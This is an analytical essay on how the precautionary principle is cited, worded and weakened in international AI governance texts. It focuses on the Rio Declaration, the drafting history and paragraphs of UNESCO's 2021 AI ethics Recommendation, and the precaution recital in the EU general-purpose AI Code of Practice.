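# References to precaution in AI governance instruments and red-line appeals

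## What precaution means in law and how to recognise it in a text

The precautionary principle is the legal idea that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, a study for the European Parliament's research service, traces it to German air-pollution law of the 1970s, where it was called the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly "foresight principle"). It spread from there to environmental agreements in the 1980s, and then to public health and other fields.

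The same idea now appears in international texts on artificial intelligence. Governments, United Nations bodies and groups of scientists have asked for action against harms that nobody has yet proven, such as the loss of human control over very capable systems. Many of these texts are soft law, meaning that states adopt them without taking on a legal duty to follow them. Others are public appeals, some of which call for red lines, which are specific AI uses or behaviours that governments would prohibit under any circumstances. Some drafters cite the precautionary principle by name, some argue from what is at stake, and some ask for early action without using the word "precaution". A government that signs a text citing the principle as an existing rule concedes much more than one that signs a plea for caution, because an opponent can later quote that concession against it.

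### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

Many later treaties borrow their wording on precaution from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In the first of its two sentences, states undertake to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities". The second contains the operative rule: where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

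The threat has to be serious or irreversible, so a grave harm that people could later repair still counts, but a nuisance does not. The uncertainty clause concerns *full* certainty, so some evidence can still be required. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on deep-sea mining from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, applies precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A bare suspicion would presumably not meet that standard.

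The last part is the easiest to misread. Principle 15 removes one argument for delay, but it doesn't order governments to ban anything, or even to act. A government can still decline a measure because it costs too much for what it achieves. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises definitions of this kind for their triple negatives, and Rio's wording has all three: a *lack* of certainty is *not* a reason for *postponing*.

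Principle 15 has two further limits when applied to AI. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea pointed out that its first sentence seems general but its second limits the principle to environmental damage, so a drafter who cites it for harm to elections or to human control over machines is arguing by analogy. The declaration is also non-binding. It gained legal force in the mining case only because separate seabed regulations require states to "apply a precautionary approach, as reflected in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration". That clause is a clear legal reference to precaution because it names the approach, cites its source and uses the verb "shall".

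### Precaution and prevention

Prevention is the duty to act against a known risk. In Bourguignon's terms, it applies where people know both the possible effects and their probabilities. Precaution starts where the effects are likely but their probability cannot be estimated, and it extends to ignorance, where even the effects are unknown.

Whether a measure is precautionary depends on what people knew about the harm when they proposed it. The European Environment Agency describes the 1950s and 1960s as a lost opportunity for precaution against smoking, which was by then thought likely to cause lung cancer. By the 1990s the harm was known, and only prevention was possible. The same ban on cigarette advertising would therefore have been precaution in 1955 and prevention in 1995.

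Prevention and precaution are closely related in law. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that states must take measures where "reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm exists", and that they should also not hold back when the science is uncertain. The Court treats both as part of due diligence, the level of care that a state owes. Many AI documents contain both. Auditors have measured how often face-recognition systems misidentify people from different groups, so a rule against those errors is prevention. A rule for systems more capable than any that now exist is precaution, because there is nothing yet to measure. The verb "prevent" does not show which kind of rule a text contains, because Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which sets out the precautionary approach, also uses it.

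### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle has no single agreed definition, and its versions differ mainly in how much they require of a government that is unsure. Bourguignon describes three versions. On the minimal reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction. On the median reading, uncertainty justifies action even if the link between cause and effect is not fully established. On the maximal reading, uncertainty obliges the authorities to regulate until someone proves there is no hazard. Bourguignon also ranks examples by how little evidence is enough for action, from the Rio Declaration through the Swedish environmental code and the French environmental charter to a 1990 ministerial declaration on pollution of the North Sea.

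The North Sea ministers strengthened their commitment to precaution considerably in three years. In 1987 they accepted that controls on the most dangerous substances might be necessary before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act "even where there is no scientific evidence" to prove such a link.

The World Charter for Nature of 1982, which is older than both, states the strong version even more plainly. In the passage quoted by NOAA, the United States government's ocean and atmosphere agency, the proponents of a risky activity "shall demonstrate that expected benefits outweigh potential damages to nature", and where they do not fully understand the possible harm, "the activities shall not proceed". The weak version still requires those who fear harm to produce some evidence of a threat, whereas the strong version shifts the burden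 of proof to those who want to go ahead, who must wait if they can't produce evidence of safety.

According to Bourguignon, most experts treat that reversal as a possible result of precaution rather than part of its definition. The European Commission took the same position in its 2000 Communication. UNESCO's 2005 definition, which covers harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain", does not include it either.

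Critics object that a strict precautionary principle would apply to every activity, because absolute certainty is impossible, and that it would have deprived the world of antibiotics and vaccines. Defenders reply that companies often do not pay for the damage they cause, and that scientists cannot reliably predict it in time. Both may be right. Bourguignon observes that critics mostly have the maximal version of the principle in mind and defenders the minimal one, so they are often discussing different rules.

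### "Principle" and "approach"

The choice between "precautionary principle" and "precautionary approach" has been disputed because the terms suggest different legal force. "Principle" sounds like a rule that already binds states, or soon will, and that another government could invoke in court or in a trade dispute, while "approach" sounds like a way of working that each government can adjust. The United States drew this distinction in the dispute over hormone-treated beef, on which the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled in January 1998. It denied that precaution was customary law and suggested that it was more an approach than a principle.

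The split was visible before Rio. The United Nations' *Adoption of the Report of the Working Group* (1992), a draft report from the last round of preparatory talks in New York, contains the rival proposals delegations introduced in March 1992. The Group of 77 in the table is the bloc of developing countries.

| Delegation | Label | On scientific uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Community | "precautionary principle" | "shall not be used as a reason" for postponing measures |
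| Australia | "precautionary principle" | "should not be used as a reason" for postponing measures |
| United States; four Nordic countries | "precautionary and preventive approaches" | "should not be a reason in itself" for postponing effective measures |
| Canada | "precautionary and preventive approaches" | no clause |
| Group of 77 and China | "precautionary measures" | "should not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures |
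| Japan | none | "should not be used as an excuse for inaction" |

The final text looks like a compromise. It takes "shall not" from the Europeans, "cost-effective" and the reference to capabilities from the developing countries, and "approach" from the Americans, Canadians and Nordics, changed from plural to singular.

The record, however, gives no delegation's argument for its choice of noun, only the competing texts. Denmark belonged to the European Economic Community, whose proposal used "principle", but it also co-sponsored the Nordic proposal, which used "approaches". Delegates introduced both proposals on 11 March. On its own, a state's use of either noun is therefore fairly weak evidence of its legal views.

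International courts have come close to treating precaution as customary law, which binds states through their general practice, but have not declared it a separate rule. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law". In 2025 the International Court of Justice used precaution as a guide for interpreting other rules and for deciding how much care states must take under their customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm.

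Recent drafters have often used both "approach" and "principle". The Court writes "precautionary approach or principle" throughout, and the high seas treaty of 2023, which NOAA quotes, commits its parties to "the precautionary principle or precautionary approach, as appropriate". The wording can also differ between translations. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noticed that one standard mining contract has "approach" in English and "principle" in French. UN texts on AI also exist in several languages.

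### Precautions in attack

The word "precaution" appears often in documents on military AI, where it usually has its meaning from the law of armed conflict rather than from the Rio Declaration. In the law of armed conflict, "precautions in attack" are duties of care on those who plan and carry out an attack. Their main source is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Commanders must do what is feasible to check that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, call off an attack if the expected civilian losses prove excessive, and warn civilians where circumstances permit.

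Here the danger is not in doubt, since an attack is meant to destroy something. The same protocol also requires soldiers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one, but this doubt is about the person's status, which scientific research on the risks of AI would not settle. A sentence that requires autonomous weapons to comply with "distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack" therefore applies the existing law of war and is not evidence that its drafters accept the precautionary principle.

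### Five questions for a text

With these distinctions in hand, five questions bring out most of what a passage on AI contains.

1. Does it name precaution? The noun is worth recording ("principle", "approach", "measures"), and the military sense does not count.
2. Does it cite a source? This might be the Rio Declaration, a treaty or a court. A passage can use the phrase "precautionary principle" as if everyone knew where it came from, which is a weaker claim than the seabed regulations make.
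3. Does it admit uncertainty? Phrases such as "potential harm" or "before the evidence is complete" do this. If there is no such admission, the passage may be about prevention.
4. What action does it require? "Shall" is stronger than "should", and a ban is stronger than a study. The American proposal for Rio shows how fine the grading can be: uncertainty should not be a reason "in itself", so a government could still cite it alongside some other reason.
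5. Who bears the burden of proof? Often nobody has assigned it. In that case it stays, in practice, with those who fear the harm.

The answers sort passages into three classes. A *legal citation* names the precautionary principle or approach and treats it as an existing rule or standard. A *moral appeal*, with or without the word "precaution", asks for early action because of what is at stake and does not rely on a legal rule. *Unnamed precaution* is a request for action before harm is proven, made without using the word. The last two can overlap, because one concerns the grounds for acting and the other the wording. An open letter that warns of catastrophe and demands a halt without mentioning precaution is both.

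Precaution often appears in law without being named, as in Japan's proposal for Rio. Another example is a 1999 order in which the Law of the Sea tribunal told Australia, New Zealand and Japan to act with "prudence and caution" over a tuna stock whose condition scientists disagreed about. Treves (1999), one of the judges, wrote in *Southern Bluefin Tuna* that this way of assessing urgency "may be called precautionary" and that the order only hinted at it. In 2025, the International Court of Justice also used the words "prudence and caution" when it told states how to use climate technologies that carry their own risks. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, reads that passage as a warning against states acting alone, for example by trying to dim sunlight.

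A text may also lack the word "precaution" because its drafters kept it out. This is called *deliberate avoidance* when drafts, negotiating records or drafters' statements show that the omission was a choice. The omission alone is not enough to show this. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea never mentions precaution, but states concluded it in 1982, ten years before the idea gained broad international recognition. In 2024 the Law of the Sea tribunal found the precautionary approach implicit in the Convention because its notion of pollution covers potential effects. Drafters may also leave the word out because they come from a field with its own vocabulary, such as engineering risk management, or because no one thought to include it.

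The Rio talks are an example of better evidence, because there is a draft, a final text and a report of what happened in between. The American, Canadian and Nordic proposals included the word "preventive", which is not in that part of the final text. Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, reports in its account of the negotiations that the United States and the Nordic countries wanted the word and the others did not support them. The evidence on the missing word "principle" is a little weaker. The drafts show the change, but the reason has to come from other sources, mainly the United States' later arguments.

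An invented sentence shows how the method works: "In line with the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, states should not wait for scientific certainty before they restrict AI systems that may cause irreversible harm." It names precaution, cites a source and refers to scientific uncertainty. The action it calls for is modest, since "should not wait" rules out uncertainty as a reason for delay but leaves the choice of restriction open, and the sentence does not shift the burden of proof. It is therefore a legal citation of the weak version of precaution. It has slightly less authority than it appears to, because the Rio Declaration is non-binding and concerns the environment.

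The second sentence is "No company may release an AI system that can improve itself until the company has shown that people can still shut it down." It does not use the word "precaution" or cite a source, and it only implies uncertainty about whether people can shut the system down. But it bans release and puts the whole burden of proof on the company. This is unnamed precaution in its strong version, and it would bind a developer far more tightly than the first sentence, despite the first sentence's legal references. If it also included a claim that the survival of humanity depends on the ban, it would be a moral appeal as well. The sentence alone does not show whether its author avoided the word "precaution" on purpose. An earlier draft that began "Applying the precautionary principle", together with minutes recording a delegation's objection to those words, would settle the question.

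## The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

On 23 November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted common ethical standards for AI. The published text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), begins with values and principles, then gives governments policy advice on subjects ranging from data protection to museums. Very little of the text concerns precaution. Paragraphs 18 and 86 mention it by name, both in relation to the environment. Paragraph 25 covers possible harm of every kind without using the word, and paragraph 26 rejects two uses of AI on grounds other than precaution.

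### Precaution as an environmental standard

Under paragraph 18, which is part of the value "environment and ecosystem flourishing", everyone involved with an AI system must comply with applicable law and with "standards and practices, such as precaution, designed for environmental and ecosystem protection". The Recommendation includes trade, financing and disassembly in an AI system's life cycle, so the duty applies to a bank that finances a system as well as to the company that trains it.

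The Recommendation uses the word "precaution" without "principle" or "approach" after it, and gives no source. It presents precaution as an example of an existing standard, so the passage is a legal citation, though a minimal one, and adds no duty of its own. A company in a country whose environmental rules contain nothing about precaution could reasonably answer that it has no such standard to comply with. The paragraph also covers only standards designed to protect the environment, so it does not address discrimination or the loss of human control over a very capable system.

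### Possible harm of any kind

Paragraph 25, headed "Proportionality and Do No Harm", is much broader. It calls for risk assessment procedures and measures "to preclude the occurrence of such harm" whenever there is a "possible occurrence of any harm" to people, human rights, communities, society or the environment. It doesn't require proof of harm first, so it is precautionary without naming precaution. Paragraph 1 supports that reading, since it describes the whole Recommendation as a guide to the "known and unknown impacts" of AI. Paragraph 25 also covers ordinary prevention, because a harm with a well-measured probability is also "possible".

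Paragraph 25 sets a very low threshold for precaution. Unlike Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, it does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also calls for measures to "preclude" harm, which means ruling it out rather than making it less likely. Read literally, the clause would keep a hospital from using a translation app until someone had ruled out every possible misunderstanding.

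It is hard to believe that any government intended the strict reading. The text also allows a milder one, because the process starts with a risk assessment, and an assessor can conclude that a risk is too small to act on. The phrase "should be ensured" also leaves unclear who is responsible.

In most discussions of precaution, proportionality limits the regulator, whose measures should be no heavier than the risk warrants. Paragraph 25 of the Recommendation applies it to AI systems instead, so nothing in a system's life cycle "shall exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims". Despite its heading, the paragraph therefore gives little support to a developer who objects to a strict safety measure. Paragraph 11 is more useful to that developer because it makes proportionality the guide whenever two of the Recommendation's principles conflict.

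Other parts of the Recommendation contain narrower rules of the same kind. Under paragraph 51, developers should broadly test systems "identified as potential risks to human rights" before releasing them on the market. Under paragraph 122, states should regulate AI in health care so that it is "scientifically and medically proven". Both paragraphs call for evidence before a system is used, but neither mentions precaution.

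### Two uses that states should rule out

Under paragraph 26, anyone who chooses to use AI, or chooses one AI method over another, should be able to justify the choice. The method has to be proportional to a legitimate aim, must not violate human rights and should have "rigorous scientific foundations". A human should make the final decision when it may be irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. The paragraph is best known for stating that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes."

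Social scoring usually means rating people on their general behaviour and giving or denying them advantages according to the score. The paragraph defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a government that watches its population closely can still deny that its surveillance is "mass". This is a practical problem because UNESCO's 193 members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance, according to *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), a report on the adoption by the news agency IPS.

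The sentence comes close to a red line, although "should not" is weaker than a prohibition. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal, later pointed to it. The sentence is a poor example of precaution because the effect of mass surveillance on privacy is well understood, so governments could object to it without first resolving a scientific doubt. They rejected it as a disproportionate use that conflicts with human rights. The sentence shows that nearly all the world's governments can agree, at least on paper, to rule out a particular use of AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do the same for a harm that is still uncertain.

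The wording on irreversible decisions in paragraph 26 is closer to precaution, since irreversibility is one of the two triggers in the Rio Declaration. But Rio's remedy is not to postpone protective measures, whereas paragraph 26 allows the decision to go ahead as long as a person makes it.

### What paragraph 86 requires

Paragraph 86 is the only one of the four that contains the full phrase "precautionary principle". Under it, states should ensure that AI actors favour methods that need less data, energy and other resources. States should also develop requirements to ensure there is evidence either that "an AI application will have the intended effect" or that its safeguards help to support "the justification for its use". The "precautionary principle must be favoured" if "this cannot be done", and AI "should not be used" where its negative impacts on the environment are disproportionate.

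Paragraph 86 deals mostly with uncertainty about benefit, whereas precaution normally deals with uncertainty about harm. A data centre's electricity use is fairly easy to measure, but a buyer often can't tell in advance whether an AI system will do what its seller promises. The paragraph puts the burden of proving this on whoever wants to use the system, which goes further than the Rio Declaration. The most similar provision is in the World Charter for Nature of 1982, which put a similar burden on the proponents of risky activities.

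The shift is only partial. Because of the word "or", a developer who can't show that a system works may still rely on its safeguards. The evidence must be "appropriate", which could mean a controlled trial or sales figures, and the paragraph does not specify who must produce it. In practice, the developer or the buyer will produce it, since nobody else has the data.

The word "this" in "if this cannot be done" is also ambiguous. It may refer to showing that a given application works, in which case officials have to assess every system separately. Or it may refer to developing the requirements. On that reading, a state that has set up some procedure for evidence has met the requirement, and the precautionary principle applies only to states that have none. The first reading fits the sentence better, because the clause about disproportionate impacts is also about particular instances. A government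 that wanted to avoid assessing each system could still defend the second.

"Must" is as strong as the Recommendation's language gets, but "favoured" is a mild verb. By comparison, the seabed regulations that gave legal force to Principle 15 require states to "apply" a precautionary approach. Favouring a principle means leaning towards it over a competing consideration, which the paragraph does not identify. It also doesn't define the precautionary principle or cite a source for it. A reader can therefore assume either the weak version, in which uncertainty does not justify delaying protective measures, or the strong version, in which the activity has to wait.

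The sentence ends by adding that AI "should not be used" where the impacts are disproportionate. This clause would hardly be needed if favouring the precautionary principle already meant leaving the system switched off, so the principle presumably calls for something less in ordinary cases, such as a cap on energy use or a smaller trial. A defender of the stronger reading could reply that the two clauses cover different situations, missing evidence and excessive damage, and that both can end with the system switched off. The wording allows this, but the weaker reading fits "favoured" better.

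The paragraph's scope is harder to determine. Its sentence about evidence is not explicitly limited to environmental matters. It could apply to a diagnostic program, whose intended effect is a correct diagnosis and whose safeguards protect patients rather than the environment. The phrase "the justification for its use" also recalls paragraph 26, which applies to all AI. Someone who reads the sentence alone could fairly conclude that the precautionary principle governs any AI system that nobody has shown to work.

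The context makes the narrow, environmental reading of paragraph 86 more convincing. The paragraph is in the chapter on "Environment and Ecosystems", opens with the environmental impact of resource-hungry methods, and ends with impacts on the environment. Paragraph 18, the only other paragraph of the four to name precaution, is also about the environment. Paragraph 25 was the obvious place for a general rule, but it does not use the word. A diplomat could still accurately quote the sentence from paragraph 86 in a debate about medical AI, but would be arguing by analogy.

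### A traffic system that may not work

To illustrate the paragraph's effect, suppose a city wants a large AI model to control its traffic lights. The model would use 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly as much as 3,000 European homes. In a six-month trial, journey times fell by 1 per cent, but they normally vary by about 3 per cent from month to month, so the improvement may be noise.

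City officials first have to consider efficiency. If a conventional program that reads road sensors would do the job for a hundredth of the energy, they should favour it and need not consider the model further. If the seller persuades them that no simpler program can handle their roads, they still need evidence, which the trial has not provided, that the model will have its intended effect.

The seller can still offer safeguards. It might accept a limit on power use and agree that the old timers will be restored after a year if traffic has not improved. Officials could treat these safeguards as support for the justification and go ahead, even though nobody has shown that the model works.

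If the seller refuses, the precautionary principle "must be favoured". Under the principle's weak version, the city might impose a power limit itself and let the model run, while under the strong version it waits for better evidence.

The choice between the two versions matters less than one might expect, because of the rule on disproportionate impacts. To decide whether an impact is disproportionate, officials have to weigh it against the benefit, and this model has no proven benefit. Using ten gigawatt-hours a year for no demonstrable gain is hard to call proportionate, so the model should stay off under either version. The meaning of "favoured" matters more for systems with a moderate footprint, where the damage alone would not decide the question.

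A second program, also hypothetical, rates job applicants from videos of their faces. Nobody has shown that its ratings predict how well people work. It runs on an office laptop and uses hardly any electricity. On the wide reading of paragraph 86, the employer must favour the precautionary principle. On the narrow reading, the paragraph does not apply because the program has almost no effect on the environment. The applicants would still have some protection under paragraph 26, which includes standards of rigorous scientific foundations and respect for human rights but does not mention precaution.

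### How the wording changed

UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all regions in March 2020 to write a draft. They met online because of the pandemic and finished UNESCO's *First version of a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics* (2020), dated 15 May, in about six weeks. A public consultation drew more than 50,000 comments over the summer, and the experts revised their text into UNESCO's *First draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September. Government negotiators then agreed on UNESCO's *Draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June 2021. The table uses the paragraph numbers of the adopted text.

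| Passage | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental value (18) | environmental law, no "precaution" | adds "such as precaution" | keeps the phrase |
| Proportionality (25) | no clause on harm | adds measures against possible harm to people and the environment | adds human rights, communities and society |
| Choice of AI method (26) | no ban | no ban; a human decides in life-and-death cases | adds irreversible decisions and the ban on social scoring and mass surveillance |
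| Efficient methods and evidence (86) | only a duty to assess and reduce environmental impact | evidence requirement, as paragraph 88 | adds the precautionary principle and the rule against disproportionate impacts |

The experts added precaution to paragraph 18 in August or early September 2020, in response to the consultation. UNESCO's September draft gives only totals for the consultation, such as the more than 800 replies to the online questionnaire, so it is not clear whose comment prompted the change.

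The same revision made the text more precautionary about everyday harms and the environment, but less explicit about the largest harms. In UNESCO's May version, the passage on safety supported research into the risks of "long-term AI" in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". The September draft still calls for research on safety risks, but that passage no longer mentions long-term AI or catastrophe.

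The precautionary principle in paragraph 86 was added later, between September 2020 and 25 June 2021. UNESCO's staff may have added it while working written comments into the text in January and February 2021. Forty-eight member states and two observers had sent those comments by the end of 2020. The revised draft went to governments in March with UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021). Alternatively, a government may have proposed the sentence during the talks that began in April.

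The ban on social scoring was probably added during the negotiations between April and June 2021, judging by two comments from Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation in London. At the end of April, GPD's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) criticised the draft then under negotiation for reserving the final human decision for "scenarios that involve life and death decisions", which was the wording from the previous September. In August, GPD (2021) commented on the final text and welcomed the ban as something the Recommendation "now" contained. The comments do not prove when the ban was added, because the April one deals with only one sentence of the paragraph.

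Neither of GPD's comments mentions the precautionary principle. GPD was reading for human rights, so the omission is of little help in dating the sentence, but it does suggest that the addition attracted little attention. In its April comment, GPD also complained that the draft contained around 100 detailed policy recommendations in no order of priority, so important ones got lost among minor ones. Paragraph 86 is a good example. It immediately follows a list of helpful environmental uses for AI and begins as advice on choosing efficient methods.

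UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) covers the whole negotiation and attributes many proposals to particular countries, but it does not identify who proposed adding the ban or the precautionary principle.

According to the report, about 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. The first session, in late April, got through only a small part of the text, so delegates held more than 40 hours of informal consultations over three weeks with 130 experts from 70 countries. They discussed over 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134, which include the ban and paragraph 86. Governments approved the results in a second formal session from 21 to 25 June.

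Delegates could not agree on paragraph 25 in April and left it in brackets, the usual sign for disputed text. In June they withdrew their amendments and approved the paragraph "as original", in the words of UNESCO's rapporteur. The record does not show what the amendments would have changed or why their sponsors withdrew them. It is only a guess that some sponsors wanted a higher threshold than "any harm", or a mention of precaution. "Original" presumably refers to the draft that governments received in March. If so, the references to human rights, communities and society, which are missing from the earlier September version, came from the written comments and not from the negotiations in April and June.

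Delegates could have their concerns about a passage recorded, and many did. Singapore was concerned that a sentence on sharing computer code was too general, Japan did not want to close the discussion on legal personality for AI, and Russia and Iran objected to the phrase on whistle-blowers. The UNESCO rapporteur's report lists no reservation to the ban on social scoring or to the precautionary principle. This does not show that every delegation supported them, since delegates may have cared more about other paragraphs. But a government that now wants to distance itself from either provision cannot cite an objection recorded in that report.

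The United States attended only as an observer because it was not then a member of UNESCO. It had argued at the World Trade Organization that precaution was an approach rather than a principle. Its observer status may have made the phrase "precautionary principle" easier to adopt, although the record contains no argument about the phrase.

### UNESCO's own broader definition

UNESCO already had a definition of the precautionary principle that would have suited AI. It appears in *The Precautionary Principle*, a 2005 report by UNESCO's ethics commission, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST). Under this definition, people should act to avoid or reduce "morally unacceptable harm" that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". Harm counts as morally unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair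 to present or future generations, or is imposed on people without adequate consideration of their human rights.

This definition is much wider than the Rio Declaration's, because it covers more than environmental damage. It would include a face-recognition system that might wrongly send people to prison, or a system that people might be unable to shut down, provided that scientific analysis made the danger plausible. It also excludes trivial and purely imaginary harms, a threshold that paragraph 25 of the Recommendation lacks. It could have been used almost word for word as a workable general rule on precaution for AI.

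The drafters knew of COMEST. Paragraph 3 of the Recommendation refers to the commission's 2019 study on AI ethics, and governments deliberately kept COMEST's name in the chapter on promoting the text. But the list of documents in the preamble omits COMEST's 2005 report. The closest thing to a source on precaution in that list is another environmental text, UNESCO's 2017 declaration on the ethics of climate change, which has an article on the precautionary approach.

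No draft or statement explains the omission, so it does not count as deliberate avoidance. One plausible explanation is that most people who work on international rules know precaution as a term of environmental law and would use it out of habit in the chapter on energy and resources.

Governments' attitude to ethics may also explain why COMEST's definition would have faced resistance in the negotiations, though it does not show that anyone tried to include it. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, several governments worried that ethical values might replace existing law, and delegates insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. GPD pressed the same point from outside and criticised undefined terms such as "quality of life" and "just" societies. A rule based on "morally unacceptable" harm would have met these objections, even though COMEST spelled out what the phrase meant.

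The experts may also have thought they did not need it, since paragraph 25 already covers any possible harm to anyone. On paper, that is more than COMEST asked for.

### What "voluntary" means

UNESCO's member states can adopt two main kinds of standard, conventions and recommendations. A convention binds the states that ratify it. States do not ratify a recommendation, which invites them to put its principles and norms into effect. UNESCO's constitution obliges members to submit a new recommendation to their competent authorities within a year, but those authorities do not have to act on it.

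The preamble is explicit that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", a phrase Russia proposed. Several other governments considered it superfluous, since everyone knew the text was non-binding, but they accepted it.

The phrase weakens every "must" that follows, including the one in paragraph 86. A minister who approves an energy-intensive system without any evidence that it works does not break international law by ignoring that paragraph. But states are still bound by duties that they have accepted elsewhere and the Recommendation repeats, including those in human rights treaties and the environmental law in paragraph 18.

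The Recommendation's voluntary status may also have helped the stronger language survive. In the last debate, on the role of companies, delegates agreed not to weaken the text too much, partly because it was non-binding and partly because they had just added the words "on a voluntary basis". They had rejected a Russian and Iranian proposal to mention domestic legislation for similar reasons. UNESCO's rapporteur does not connect these decisions with paragraph 86, but governments can accept "the precautionary principle must be favoured" far more easily when nobody can enforce it.

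Although the Recommendation is non-binding, GPD expected many states to look to it for guidance, because no global treaty on AI existed, and others to cite it in negotiations elsewhere. The second use is probably more important for precaution, because a delegate who wants the principle in another AI text can point out that UNESCO's members have already used the phrase.

Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, as saying that states are responsible for applying the text "at their level" and that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly on their progress.

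Paragraph 49 also commits UNESCO to developing two tools, which it published in 2023. The readiness assessment helps a government assess how prepared its laws, institutions and infrastructure are. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular AI system, which makes it the natural place to apply paragraph 86. An assessor could ask a public agency for evidence that a system works, check the safeguards if there is no such evidence, and apply the precautionary principle if the safeguards are also inadequate.

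The Recommendation does not require the tools to work in this way. Its paragraphs on impact assessment, 50 to 53, cover human rights, labour rights, the environment, public participation and testing before release, but do not refer to paragraph 86 or to precaution. GPD regarded the impact assessment as one of the most significant results of the negotiation. It quotes the standard for the methodology, which requires "rigorous scientific research" and a basis in international human rights law, but not precaution.

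Governments argued more about the assessment tools than about the precautionary principle. The experts' September draft had promised a "globally accepted methodology" for impact assessment. The adopted text instead refers to "a UNESCO methodology", with support for "interested Member States". Russia wanted both tools to be available only "upon request". Many other states disagreed, and delegates replied that "interested Member States" already made clear that UNESCO would work only with governments that wanted its help. A country that never asks for help can therefore skip both assessments. Completing them fulfils what paragraph 49 envisages, even if no one has considered what the precautionary principle would mean for the system in question.

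## European instruments that mention precaution

UNESCO's members named the precautionary principle without defining it or giving a source. Drafters in the European Union can cite the Union's founding treaties, which since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 have stated that its environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle". The clause is now in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). A European text on AI could therefore invoke binding law, whereas UNESCO could rely only on soft law and general usage.

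The main European texts on AI say little about precaution. The EU's AI Act does not mention the precautionary principle, though a voluntary code that supplements the Act mentions it in an introductory recital. The Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation that deals mainly with human rights, recommended a precautionary approach to algorithms in 2020 but left the word "precautionary" out of its 2024 treaty on AI.

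### The principle in EU law

Article 191 covers only the environment and does not define precaution. The Union's courts have applied precaution more widely. In 2002 the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) ruled on an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster. The manufacturer, Pfizer, argued that nobody had proved that the practice spread antibiotic resistance to people. The court upheld the ban because the authorities did not have to wait for proof, though they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Later that year, in a case about appetite suppressants, the same court described precaution as a general principle of law that protects public health and safety as well as the environment.

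The European Commission explained how officials should use the principle in its *Communication on the precautionary principle* of February 2000. They first evaluate the possible harm and the remaining uncertainty scientifically, as completely as the evidence allows. Politicians then decide whether society should accept the risk. Any measure they take must be proportionate to the protection they want, consistent with their treatment of similar risks, and free of arbitrary discrimination. They must also examine the costs and benefits, review the measure as the science develops, and decide who must produce the missing evidence. A total ban can meet these conditions, but the Commission warned that it is not always proportionate.

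The Communication is a policy statement, not legislation. It is still a useful standard for AI governance texts because it separates scientists' estimate of how large a risk is from public authorities' decision about whether people should have to bear it.

### The recital in the Code of Practice

The AI Act gives extra duties to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to fulfil them. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. In a statement included in *Safety & Security Chapter*,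 the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the experts said they expected the safety and security chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

In recital (g) of that chapter, headed "Precautionary Principle", the signatories recognise the principle's "important role", particularly for systemic risks where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". The word "particularly" means the principle could also apply to better-understood risks. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Every signatory has to consider four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control is the most obvious case for precaution, since it includes dangers from models that can improve themselves or resist changes to their goals.

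In practice, the recital means that companies should extrapolate from current rates of adoption and technical progress when they identify systemic risks. For example, if a model has 5 million users and the number doubles every six months, its provider should look for dangers that would arise with 20 million users a year later.

This is sensible, but it gives the precautionary principle only a small role. The principle normally bears on whether to act despite uncertainty, whereas the recital applies it only to which risks a company lists, and a company could make the same forecast without the principle.

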